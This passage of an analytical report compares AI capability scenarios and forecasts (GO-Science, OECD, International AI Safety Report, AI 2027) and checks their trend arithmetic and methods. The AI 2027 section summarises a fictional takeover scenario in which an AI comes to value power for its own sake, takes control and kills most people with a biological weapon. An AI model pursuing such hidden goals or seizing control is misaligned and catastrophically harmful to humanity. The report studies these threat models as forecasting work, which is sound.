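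Organisations that use the scenarios can narrow the range further. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted them for its own planning and treated advanced AI as a baseline assumption. It kept "Augmented Growth", "Transformation Economy" and "Take-Off" and left out the two in which progress slows. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI industry to check whether its versions were credible and complete. The interviews could improve the details of the three scenarios, but the department had already ruled out slower progress before holding them.

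### The forecasts behind the 2026 scenarios

The evidence annex relies on trend data far more than on dates predicted by experts. It cites METR's time horizons and many figures from the research group Epoch AI on computing power, training data, costs and the lag between open and closed models. It does not cite the AI Impacts surveys, LEAP or Metaculus. In 2023, *Future risks of frontier AI* gave reasons for caution about such sources. It noted the familiar problems with survey questions and samples, and added that numerical forecasts can leave out regulation, culture and what people might achieve by combining several AI systems.

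Extending a trend also takes judgement, because the result depends on which past period a team uses. The report's introduction says that the length of software tasks that AI completes about half the time rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or roughly one every three months. The annex, however, says that the length doubles about every seven months. METR's estimate of 12 hours is very uncertain, but even its lower bound of 5 hours would mean a doubling in less than four months.

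The choice affects the middle of the capability scale, where progress continues "based on current trends" and AI completes tasks that would take a skilled person a month or longer. A month's work is about 170 hours, or 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. AI would reach that level in spring 2028 if task length doubles every seven months, or early in 2027 if it doubles every three. Even at the slower pace, AI would be completing tasks that take a person nearly two years by the end of 2030.

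"A month or longer" is consistent with that, and the team had good reasons for caution. It notes that METR's tasks are tidier than most office work and that its own trajectories do not simply extend any one benchmark. Success half the time is also a low standard for an employer. But even the horizon for 80 percent success, which was 3.1 hours in May 2026, would pass four months by the end of 2030 if it kept doubling every seven months. "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy" therefore describe somewhat slower progress than a straight continuation of METR's trend.

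At least one other projection in the annex needs correcting. The annex says that the performance of the leading computing clusters doubles every 10 months and that by 2028 they could be about 20 times as powerful as today's. But doubling every 10 months from June 2026 to the end of 2028 gives only an eightfold increase. A 20-fold increase would fit a starting date about a year earlier.

These trends also explain why even the lowest capability score, 1, describes AI that is "substantially more capable" than the systems of 2026. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows after 2028, but by then AI already outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The lowest level of the 2023 scale, where AI only answered requests under human oversight, was out of date by 2026 because agents could already carry out long tasks with little help.

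Raising the minimum level of AI capability in the scenarios was sensible, but it left out the possibility that AI barely improves. If a war over Taiwan cut off most of the world's advanced chips, or investors stopped paying for larger models, AI in 2030 might be little better than it was in 2026. A department that has signed long contracts on the assumption of steady improvement should know what it would do in that case. It would have to write that scenario itself or borrow one, such as the OECD's plateau scenario.

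## The OECD's AI trajectories, built from interviews and trends

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises its mostly wealthy member countries on policy, published AI scenarios in February 2026. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four futures that differ in how fast AI improves: Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Unlike the UK scenarios, they do not differ in how widely people use AI or how well governments cooperate.

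Hobbs and colleagues combined four inputs. A literature review supplied reasons for and against each scenario, such as an estimate that by 2030 developers could train a model with 10,000 times GPT-4's computing power. Nine interviews and a wider review supplied expert opinion, and the team extrapolated trends to quantify each scenario. They also used foresight methods, namely trend analysis, horizon scanning (looking for early signs of change), driver mapping (listing the forces behind change) and technology road mapping (setting out the advances a technology still needs). They name these foresight methods but do not show what each produced, so readers cannot tell how much the methods shaped the scenarios.

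### An earlier survey of 131 items

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures, which reviewed the scenarios, had begun in 2023 by considering which possible effects of AI deserve governments' attention. According to a meeting summary by the OECD (2024), staff and members compiled a list of 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions. Members rated each item from 0 to 10 for importance and for "actionability", meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will.

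The importance rating combined the size of an effect with its probability. An unlikely disaster and an almost certain nuisance could both score 6, so a scenario writer could not use the ratings to judge how likely an effect was.

The OECD also calculated the variance of the ratings to show where members disagreed. But when staff turned the results into desirable and undesirable futures, they selected items by importance and actionability. They took the top fifth for importance, about 26 items, and kept those in the upper half of the actionability scale. In one resulting pair of futures, AI's benefits were either spread widely or went to a select few.

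The OECD chose factors that were important and actionable, instead of important and uncertain. As a result, its scenarios omitted the serious risks that members thought governments could do little about. Those may be the risks that a government most needs to consider when testing its plans.

Some members objected that the survey had neglected the speed of change, which affects how well people can respond. In November 2024 the group agreed to work on scenarios for how AI's abilities might develop. By March 2025, according to the OECD (2025), the group's co-chair Michael Schönstein was proposing four levels: a plateau, then incremental, substantial and transformative advances. Hobbs and colleagues do not date their interviews, so it is unclear whether the interviewees could still have changed the number of levels.

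The group did influence other choices. Its members questioned the original target year of 2035 and asked for information about 2030. Several also complained that the four levels ranked AI only by capability and left out reliability, adoption and governance. Others replied that scenarios with too many variables would be hard to compare. The published paper follows a compromise from that meeting to describe technical abilities first and leave their use in society for later work. It does not follow Schönstein's proposal to assess how likely each scenario was.

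### Nine interviews

Hobbs and colleagues chose nine interviewees with deep knowledge of computer science or robotics. Five work in Europe: Fredrik Heintz at Linköping University, Gopal Ramchurn at Southampton, Nick Jennings at Loughborough, Susan Leavy at University College Dublin and Jonas Sandbrink at the UK's AI Security Institute. The others are Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, Stuart Russell at Berkeley, Álvaro Soto at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile and Hiroshi Ishiguro, who directs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University.

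None of them represented a company that builds leading AI models. That avoided the commercial interests that worried GO-Science, but it left out the people who see new models first. Sandbrink may be an exception, since his institute tests some models before release. Nobody was from Africa, China or India, although India's delegation was among nine that commented on the work.

The list also lacks an economist. Hobbs and colleagues treat a fall in investment as one way progress could stall, and members of the Expert Group said in March 2025 that a plateau would probably mean a collapse in investment. An economist would be a more obvious person to ask about the likelihood of such a collapse than a computer scientist or roboticist.

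The interviewees answered eight questions, which covered the best performance they expected from AI by 2030, what it would still be unable to do, how much human help it would need, and the evidence for their views. They also said whether different abilities would improve together, and when, if ever, AI would exceed human performance on most relevant capabilities with little or no human input. The interviewers did not ask for a probability, or for a level of ability that the expert would rule out.

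The experts largely agreed on which abilities would improve fastest. They expected rapid progress in well-defined tasks such as mathematics and programming, in expert knowledge, and in longer computer tasks. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, long-term planning and open-ended work with other people.

The experts disagreed about how far current methods would go. Some thought more reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful answers, could make AI more creative, while others thought current designs fundamentally limit creativity. They also disagreed about whether skill at exam-style problems would extend to long plans in changing surroundings, and whether AI trained on text, images and sensor data would come to understand cause and effect in the physical world.

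### Four ways to bend a trend

For its numbers, the team used METR's time horizons and extended the trend for seven kinds of task, with doubling times from 2.5 months for science questions to 20 months for driving. The software trend has the best data. It starts from OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes, and doubles every seven months. (The text of the annex gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes. Since 137 minutes is 2 hours 17 minutes, somebody probably misread the hours.)

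Progress Continues keeps the doubling time at seven months. From October 2025, when the team stopped collecting evidence, to mid-2030 is about 56 months, or eight doublings:

137 minutes × 2⁸ = 35,072 minutes, or about 585 hours

Hobbs and colleagues give this as 24 days, which is correct only if a day means 24 hours of work. METR measures working time, and someone who works eight hours a day would need 73 days. The paper's one-month cut-off likewise stands for 730 hours, which is more than four months of full-time work. If the labour ministry reads "24 days" as working days, it will underestimate the size of the task by a factor of three.

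| Scenario | Doubling time for software tasks | Length by mid-2030, as published | In eight-hour days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | One more doubling, then none | 4 hours | About half a day |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | About 7 |
| Progress Continues | Seven months throughout | 24 days | 73 |
| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | More than a month | More than 91 |

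These task lengths are for a 50 percent success rate. At 80 percent, GPT-5's horizon was 26 minutes, and eight doublings would bring it to 111 hours, or 14 working days.

In the formula for Progress Accelerates, the length of tasks AI can complete doubles in 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.67, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the last. This endless series adds up to 7 / (1 − 0.9) = 70 months, so AI would complete infinitely long tasks by August 2031. Hobbs and colleagues avoid this by stopping at tasks of one month, beyond which they consider the measure unreliable. None of the experts estimated the 10 percent rate, which Hobbs and colleagues call "relatively arbitrary". That rate puts the scenario in 2030, but it would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, and could arrive in 2034 if each came only 3 percent faster.

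The curves are also hard to tell apart at first. After one year, the software horizon would be about 7 hours in Progress Slows, 7.5 in Progress Continues and 8 in Progress Accelerates. The uncertainty in METR's estimates for single models is much larger than these differences, so a government could not tell from a year of such data which path AI was following.

### Scores from 1 to 5

The paper also describes each scenario with the OECD's AI Capability Indicators, nine scales on which 5 means roughly human level. A network of AI researchers, psychologists and other experts developed the scales and used them to score the best AI of late 2024. The scenarios' scores for 2030 are hypothetical.

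| Capability | Late 2024 and Progress Stalls | Progress Slows | Progress Continues | Progress Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
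| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The low scores for robots match what the interviewees expected. But no formula connects a task length of 24 days to a score of 4, and Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that METR's kinds of task do not correspond to the nine capabilities, so the scores must rest largely on judgement. The scores are also coarse. In Progress Slows, five of the nine capabilities improve but do not reach the next whole number, so they score the same as in Progress Stalls.

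The scales are more useful for showing uneven progress. Each scenario has two variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than others. In "Digital-Only AI", a variant of Progress Continues, AI still scores 4 for problem solving but only 2 for both physical capabilities. A labour ministry could use this variant to plan for job losses among accountants but not electricians.

### From disagreement to "all plausible"

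Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence cannot exclude any of the four scenarios or their variants, and that the experts' views support this. But the interviews support a narrower conclusion, because the experts' expectations for 2030 fitted Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, but only some considered Progress Accelerates plausible, and only some a stall. Others doubted that AI would match human abilities even within decades.

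The team seems to have kept any scenario that at least one expert found plausible. Under that rule, adding experts can only widen the range. If each of nine experts independently has a 20 percent chance of calling an extreme scenario plausible, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87 percent, so passing this test gives a scenario little support.

The scenarios can differ in likelihood even when experts have low confidence about how likely each one is. One expert may be unsure whether the chance of a stall is 2 or 10 percent, and another whether it is 30 or 60 percent. Neither expert can rule out a stall, but a government should prepare very differently in the two cases.

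Keeping all four scenarios makes sense when wrongly excluding one would do far more harm than preparing for it. For example, a labour ministry can cheaply check whether its benefits system would cope if claims doubled in a year. To justify that check, it only needs to know that AI could plausibly cause such a rise. The experts also had good reason to be cautious, since most forecasters had recently underestimated AI.

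The range does not help the ministry choose between plans. A ten-year programme to retrain office workers might suit Progress Slows but be largely wasted in Progress Accelerates, and both are plausible. The scenarios and variants run from almost no progress to superintelligence, so hardly any outcome in 2030 could show that the range was wrong.

Hobbs and colleagues could have said more without assigning probabilities. They argue against Progress Stalls on the grounds that some algorithmic innovations are likely by 2030, and that larger models and more reasoning training are likely to bring at least small gains. Both are reasons to doubt that AI will stand still. They could also have included the experts' preference for the two middle scenarios in the executive summary. According to the OECD, one member at the Expert Group's November 2024 meeting suggested handling disagreement by showing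 the distribution of responses instead of seeking consensus. With nine interviewees, they could have shown in a single line how many considered each scenario plausible.

### Progress Stalls after a year

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best AI of mid-2030 closely resembles the best AI of 2025. The limit on software tasks is 4 hours, which the team rounded down from 4.6. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of roughly five hours, had already passed that limit more than two months before the OECD published the paper.

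Estimates for single models are uncertain, but later evidence is much clearer. By May 2026 the 80 percent horizon had reached 3.1 hours, seven times GPT-5's 26 minutes. Under Progress Stalls it would have been no more than 52 minutes, and even under Progress Accelerates it would not have reached 3.1 hours until spring 2027. METR changed its set of tasks between the two measurements, so the comparison is approximate, but the change is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

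AI advanced at least as far in mathematics. In the Progress Stalls scenario, AI can do some university-level mathematics but struggles with new problems. By September 2026, the best score on FrontierMath had risen from about 20 percent to 94 percent, and AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

A plateau at the 2025 level is therefore no longer plausible for software or mathematics. The scenario may still describe robots well, since progress on computer tasks is a poor guide to progress on physical tasks. These results also do not show that the Progress Accelerates scenario has begun, because it requires human-level scores on seven of the nine capabilities.

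AI progress could still plateau later. Hobbs and colleagues suggest that AI could advance quickly until 2027 and then stop improving. A shortage of money, power or new ideas could cause this. The ministry should keep a scenario in which progress stalls, but start it from what AI can do in late 2026. This would resemble GO-Science's "Slow Burn", but with an earlier and sharper slowdown.

### Beside forecasts in the International AI Safety Report

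The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, reviews the science of advanced AI for governments. Its second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in the same month as the OECD paper. It presents the OECD's four scenarios alongside numerical forecasts, several of them from the Forecasting Research Institute. Bengio and colleagues shortened the scenarios, leaving out the capability scores and the variants. They compared the AI in Progress Slows to a useful assistant, in Progress Continues to an expert collaborator, and in Progress Accelerates to a human-level remote worker.

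Most of the forecasts cover single measures, such as the LEAP experts' median forecast for FrontierMath. Readers can check such a forecast but can't tell which scenario it supports, because the scenarios don't include FrontierMath scores.

In a pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20 percent, and superforecasters gave 8 percent, that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would triple the pace of progress. On the OECD's curve for Progress Accelerates, the doubling time falls to a third of its original length after about 47 months, in 2029. The study and the OECD define progress differently, but a reader could take 8 to 20 percent as a rough guide to the chance of something like Progress Accelerates.

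The study's estimate rose to 18 percent if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long research projects. In the Progress Continues scenario, AI can do many professional tasks that take a month. A scenario writer could therefore use this conditional forecast to estimate how likely a world like Progress Continues is to turn into one like Progress Accelerates. Bengio and colleagues present both the forecasts and the scenarios but do not connect them in this way.

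Their chapter also gives two different impressions of where current trends lead. In its opening summary, AI is expected to complete software tasks lasting "multiple days" by 2030, while in the Progress Continues scenario it does professional tasks lasting about a month. The shorter figure assumes an 80 percent success rate, but the longer one, from the OECD's extrapolation, assumes only 50 percent, so a ministry that used it would be planning around AI that fails at half of these tasks.

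Bengio and colleagues add that there is little expert consensus on which trajectory is most likely. They do not mention that the OECD's interviewees mostly expected something between Progress Slows and Progress Continues. Their report is also not an independent check on the OECD's range, because seven of the nine interviewees worked on the report, Bengio as chair and the other six as senior advisers.

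## AI 2027, built from its authors' own forecasts

*AI 2027* describes one path in detail, almost month by month, and has two endings. A small team with strong views wrote it for the AI Futures Project, whereas the UK government and the OECD each collected opinions and wrote several scenarios to cover them. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean worked out the content, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more engaging.

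In an AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario is so detailed because many people had said that AI might take over, but hardly anyone had worked out how it would happen.

### The story and its endings

In *AI 2027*, a fictional US company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research. By early 2026 its algorithms improve 50 percent faster than they would without AI. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model by copying its weights, the numbers that make it work. OpenBrain develops a superhuman AI coder in March, and by the end of the year it has superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task. Staff find signs that the AI has goals of its own, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

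In the race ending, which the authors thought more likely, the company carries on. AI comes to run both countries and in 2030 kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, the company switches to a safer design and its AI turns out to share human goals, although the developers have only a few months to check.

Lifland says the team added the second ending partly to see what success would require and partly so that readers wouldn't think the team was sure of disaster. They first tried to write a version in which people gain much more time to make AI safe, but couldn't find a believable way for international politics to allow it. Their failure warns that this extra time may be hard to get, though other writers might have found a way.

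The endings differ in what people decide, but advanced AI arrives at the same time in all of them. AI 2027 therefore has no scenario for a labour ministry that wants to prepare for superhuman coders in 2033.

### Which inputs drove the story

Besides the story, the project published research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, security and AI's goals. Takeoff is the period between AI that automates coding and superintelligence. When Kokotajlo and Lifland later tried to reconstruct the process, they said that they had worked on the story and the supplements in parallel for months, and that the inputs had influenced the work in quite different ways. Many readers had assumed that the team built the models first and then wrote a story from the results.

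| Input | Part it played |
|---|---|
| Projections of computing power | Went straight into the story, from early 2024 onwards |
| Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Set the date of 2027 |
| Takeoff forecast | Supplied the milestones and how much AI speeds up research at each, and perhaps changed their timing |
| Forecast of AI's goals | Decided what the AI in the story wants |
| Security forecast | Confirmed that the theft was likely and shaped the cyberattacks |
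| Timelines model | Checked that 2027 was plausible |

According to Lifland, it mattered how easily the scenario could be revised. The team could replace a figure for computing power without changing the plot, but moving the arrival of AGI by a year meant rewriting much of the text.

The goals forecast began as a list of guesses about the goals an advanced AI might have. The team had to give the AI some goal in the story, so they used the guess they thought most likely, which was that AI would come to value things that help with almost any goal, such as power, for their own sake. Lifland recalls giving this guess a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. The team therefore expected one of the most important details in the story to be wrong.

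The researcher Tom Davidson had also modelled, in earlier work, how quickly AI would improve once it began to automate its own research. The team used a simplified version of his model to set the pace of its first practice scenario, most of which it threw away.

AI Futures Project's *About Us* reports that more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which hundreds of people acted out the development of AGI, also informed the scenario. The four-hour exercise starts in April 2027, when a US company has a superhuman coder and China has stolen a copy. Most runs end with superintelligence, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few lead to a world war. The exercises can suggest how governments might react, but they can't test whether a superhuman coder will exist by April 2027, because every run starts with one.

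Hundreds of people read drafts, including Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic about rapid progress. But Lifland estimates that the timelines model received about 5 percent as much effort as the scenario, and almost none of the people who were sent both looked at the model.

### Where the year 2027 came from

Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI had been 2027 since December 2022. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo reasoned that AI was already good at most things except long tasks, and that developers had barely begun to train it on those. He also thought that if trends continued, AI would reach the top score by about 2027 on every test he knew of.

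Lifland, who wrote the first draft in early 2024, expected a later date than Kokotajlo. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives Lifland's median in January 2024 as 2038. Averaging the two dates would have given 2032 or 2033, but the team used Kokotajlo's.

Work on the timelines model then brought the two forecasts closer together. Lifland's median moved earlier, to 2032, in December 2024, partly because early versions of the model gave earlier dates than expected. Kokotajlo's moved later, to 2028, in February 2025. Because the model shifted the two forecasts in opposite directions, it did more than justify existing opinions. But it also made the forecasts less independent, since both now relied on it.

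The team decided that moving the story to 2028 wasn't worth the extra work, because the main lessons would be the same. They would have rewritten it if they had concluded from the model that 2027 was implausible. They told readers about the change in a footnote but kept 2027 in the title.

### The most likely year and the median

Kokotajlo defended the date by pointing out that 2027 was still the mode, the single most likely year. The median is the date by which the chance reaches 50 percent. This invented forecast for AGI shows how the mode and median can differ.

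| Arrival | Chance | Chance by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 12% | 12% |
| 2027 | 24% | 36% |
| 2028 | 16% | 52% |
| 2029 | 10% | 62% |
| 2030 | 8% | 70% |
| 2031–2035 | 14% | 84% |
| Later or never | 16% | 100% |

In the AI 2027 forecast, the most likely year for AGI is 2027, with only a 24 percent chance, and the median is 2028. The median is later because AGI could arrive only a year or two before 2027 but could arrive decades after it.

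Delays are also easy to leave out of a story. AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 percent chance. A writer who always picks the likelier outcome will include none of them, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. Similarly, Lifland points out that if something extraordinary has a 3 percent chance each month, it will probably happen within three years, yet no single month in the story should contain it. Lifland now thinks the team should perhaps have included more such events.

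In January 2026, The Guardian and other newspapers compared the earlier forecast's most likely year for AGI, 2027, with newer medians, which made the change in the forecasts look bigger than it was. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030. The most likely year had moved less, to about 2028 or 2029.

A writer can also misrepresent a forecast by copying several of its medians into one story, because medians of lopsided distributions cannot simply be added or subtracted. At one point Lifland's median was 2032 for AI that automates coding and 2035 for AGI. A story with both dates has a gap of three years, but Lifland's median for that gap was only 1.25 years.

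### FutureSearch's separate numbers

The team asked FutureSearch, a forecasting company, for its own estimates. These estimates appear in the timelines supplement, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which predicts when a leading company will have a superhuman coder. A company with a superhuman coder could use 5 percent of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, and each agent would finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

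Lifland and Jurkovic used two methods. The simpler one extends METR's time horizons until AI can handle tasks as long as a superhuman coder would need. The other, "benchmarks and gaps", starts with the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, the test of AI research skills. It then adds the time needed to close seven gaps between that test and real work. FutureSearch used only the second method. The table gives the median size of each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

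| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Very large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without ready-made feedback | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Simple total | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

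FutureSearch was more optimistic than the others about long tasks and more pessimistic about everything else. It differed most from Lifland on feedback. On RE-Bench, AI agents checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with about three times for human experts. FutureSearch doubted that agents that check so often would cope in an office where nobody supplies a score and colleagues want different things.

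| Median for a superhuman coder | Benchmarks and gaps | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Jurkovic | 2027 | 2028 |
| Lifland | 2028 | 2030 |
| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2033 |

All three gave later dates overall than their models did, because they allowed for things the models left out, such as political events.

FutureSearch's independence was limited. Its post, *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast*, says it adopted the AI Futures Project's method, which it considered clever. The project had mainly asked it to estimate the parameters, not to review the structure. FutureSearch also used the same range of dates as Lifland for success on RE-Bench. Its estimates could therefore reveal overconfidence about the gaps, but not errors in the method or the code. In December 2025 the project disclosed a bug that had made the model overstate how much AI would speed up research on the way to a superhuman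 coder. The bug had made the model's median about nine months too early.

The separate forecast gave readers a later date to compare with the authors' own, but it did not change the story. A team that wanted to reflect this disagreement would have written a second scenario in which the same coder arrives in about 2032.

### The critique of the timelines model

The main technical dispute concerned the time-horizon method. Lifland gave a 45 percent chance that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking 10 percent less time than the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, so n doublings take

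4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The formula always gives less than 45 months, however many doublings AI needs. In March 2025 the best 80 percent horizon was 15 minutes. Lifland's median estimate was that a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 10 working years, or 20,000 hours, which is about 16 doublings away. The formula gives 37 months for this. If the best horizon had been 15 seconds, or 60 times shorter, AI would have needed 22 doublings, but the formula gives 41 months, a delay of only four months. With a constant doubling time, the delay would be almost 27 months.

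An early critic, Peter Johnson, objected that under this model even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach AGI within a few years. The AI 2027 team admitted that it had built this part quickly, but replied that the faster curve applies only once AI has begun to learn general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, which help with tasks of any length.

In May 2025 Lifland revised the model in response to Johnson. The revised version made faster-than-exponential growth less likely at first and more likely at longer horizons. The biggest change was a better treatment of diminishing returns, which assumed, as Davidson's model does, that each doubling of total research effort brings the same amount of progress. The revisions moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029 on the time-horizon method and from December 2028 to March 2030 on the other method.

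The pseudonymous blogger titotal then published a longer critique, arguing that the faster curve had almost no support in the data, that its exact shape was arbitrary, and that a graph the team had shared did not show what the model typically predicted. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted the point about the graph, dropped one of their arguments for the faster curve, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. But they defended their conclusion, calculating that the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 was still above 10 percent without the faster curve. They also argued that nobody had data on many of the factors that matter, and that theirs was the least bad model available.

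Being the least bad is a good reason to publish a model, but not to rely on its dates. Lifland argues for the faster curve because he thinks AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length. Its time horizon would then be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. The argument is reasonable, but it can't be used to tell whether the curve will bend upwards in 2027 or 2047. Lifland calls the difficulty of setting the curve's shape one of the method's biggest limitations.

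How much the critique damages the scenario depends on what the supplements were for. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander writes that they turn the scenario from "cool story to research-backed debate contribution". Oliver Habryka, who helped build the website, saw them as essays that explained the authors' intuitions and checked that the story was not absurd. He doubted that the timelines model had caused anyone's beliefs and wondered whether the project should have left the supplements out. Kokotajlo thought this view was somewhat accurate but said it undersold the supplements.

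The history supports Kokotajlo on most of the supplements, since the computing figures and the AI's goals came from that research. Habryka is closer to the truth about the date. Kokotajlo chose 2027 before the timelines model existed, so the model's errors do not refute the choice, but the choice then rests mainly on his own judgement. His 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 had held up well, which is a reason to take that judgement seriously, but it is much harder to check than the basis readers of the supplements might have supposed.

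### A workshop that began with writing

Lifland and others had also tried to get scenarios directly from other people. In January 2024, as work on *AI 2027* began, they held a workshop, described in *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*. Each participant first wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to superintelligence. The participants then formed groups of three and read, discussed and revised one another's scenarios.

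The discussion centered on when participants would expect superintelligence if this person's scenario came true up to a certain stage. On the same assumption, they also estimated the chance that humanity would lose control and the chance of a good future.

These conditional forecasts can show where two people disagree. Suppose one participant expects superintelligence in 2030 and another in 2045. A plain survey would record only the 15-year difference. If the second participant would switch to 2030 after seeing the first two stages come true, the two disagree about those early stages. If the second would still say 2045, they disagree about what comes later.

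Because participants write alone first, the organisers also get scenarios written before anyone has heard the others' ideas, much like the first round of a Delphi panel. Nearly all of the 23 people who filled in the feedback form thought the workshop was a good use of their time, and they generally found the writing more valuable than the discussion. Only six agreed to share their scenarios, so outsiders cannot see how much the discussions changed them.

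Dean and another organiser later ran a modified version for a student group. They dropped the conditional questions, which they considered an improvement, and asked for forecasts on seven measures of AI progress instead. Afterwards they thought that about three measures would have been enough. The new questions were easier to score, but dropping the conditional ones removed the most direct way to find out why two scenarios differed.

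### The model of December 2025 and after

The project replaced its timelines model in December 2025. The new model ties progress to effective compute instead of the calendar. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms and data. The model can therefore allow for slower growth in the 2030s, when companies can no longer expand their spending and research staff as quickly. It also has a target, the automated coder, that is easier to reach than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

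The new model's forecasts soon moved earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

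| Median for AGI | January 2024 | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030 | About mid-2029 |
| Lifland | 2038 | 2031 | January 2035 | About mid-2033 |

FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) notes that during 2025 the AI 2027 authors moved towards FutureSearch's later dates and then back. FutureSearch's own forecast moved only from 2032 to 2031. Kokotajlo attributed the authors' shift to later dates to better models and somewhat slower progress, so the shift does not show that FutureSearch's forecast influenced them.

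By mid-2026 the AI Futures Project had added two more ways to date the automated coder. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. If u is today's uplift and T is the doubling time of u − 1, uplift after t months is

1 + (u − 1) × 2^(t/T)

Kokotajlo estimated that today's uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. On these estimates, the automated coder arrives in spring 2028.

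All three methods produced similar dates. Kokotajlo said the results were independent, and their agreement made him slightly more confident. But the same people had chosen the parameters for every method, and they acknowledged they might have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Lifland had seen the results of a simple uplift model before setting the uplift parameters. Revenue, uplift and time horizons also all rose as the same coding agents improved, so the agreement adds little support for the dates.

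### How the predictions for 2025 and 2026 fared

The project has also compared the pace of real events with the pace in its scenario. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that, for the quantities it could measure, progress was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace.

| | Predicted in *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5%, up from 72% |
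| Leading company's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

If events move at 65 percent of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would take 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The project moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff.

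The 65 percent figure depends on several choices. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75 percent, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so the project averaged by category instead. The grade for time horizons depends even more on such choices. AI progress was at 104 percent of the pace in a typical model run that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 66 percent of the pace in the faulty graph the team originally shared. The team also graded its own work and called most of the descriptive predictions accurate without a fixed standard.

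In mid-2026 the project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It considered the section on early 2026, titled "Coding Automation", very accurate. The next section was mostly wrong. In it, China begins to nationalise AI research and concentrates its computing power in one enormous site, but the project had seen no sign of either. The scenario was roughly right that Chinese models would be six months behind, but too optimistic about security at the leading US companies.

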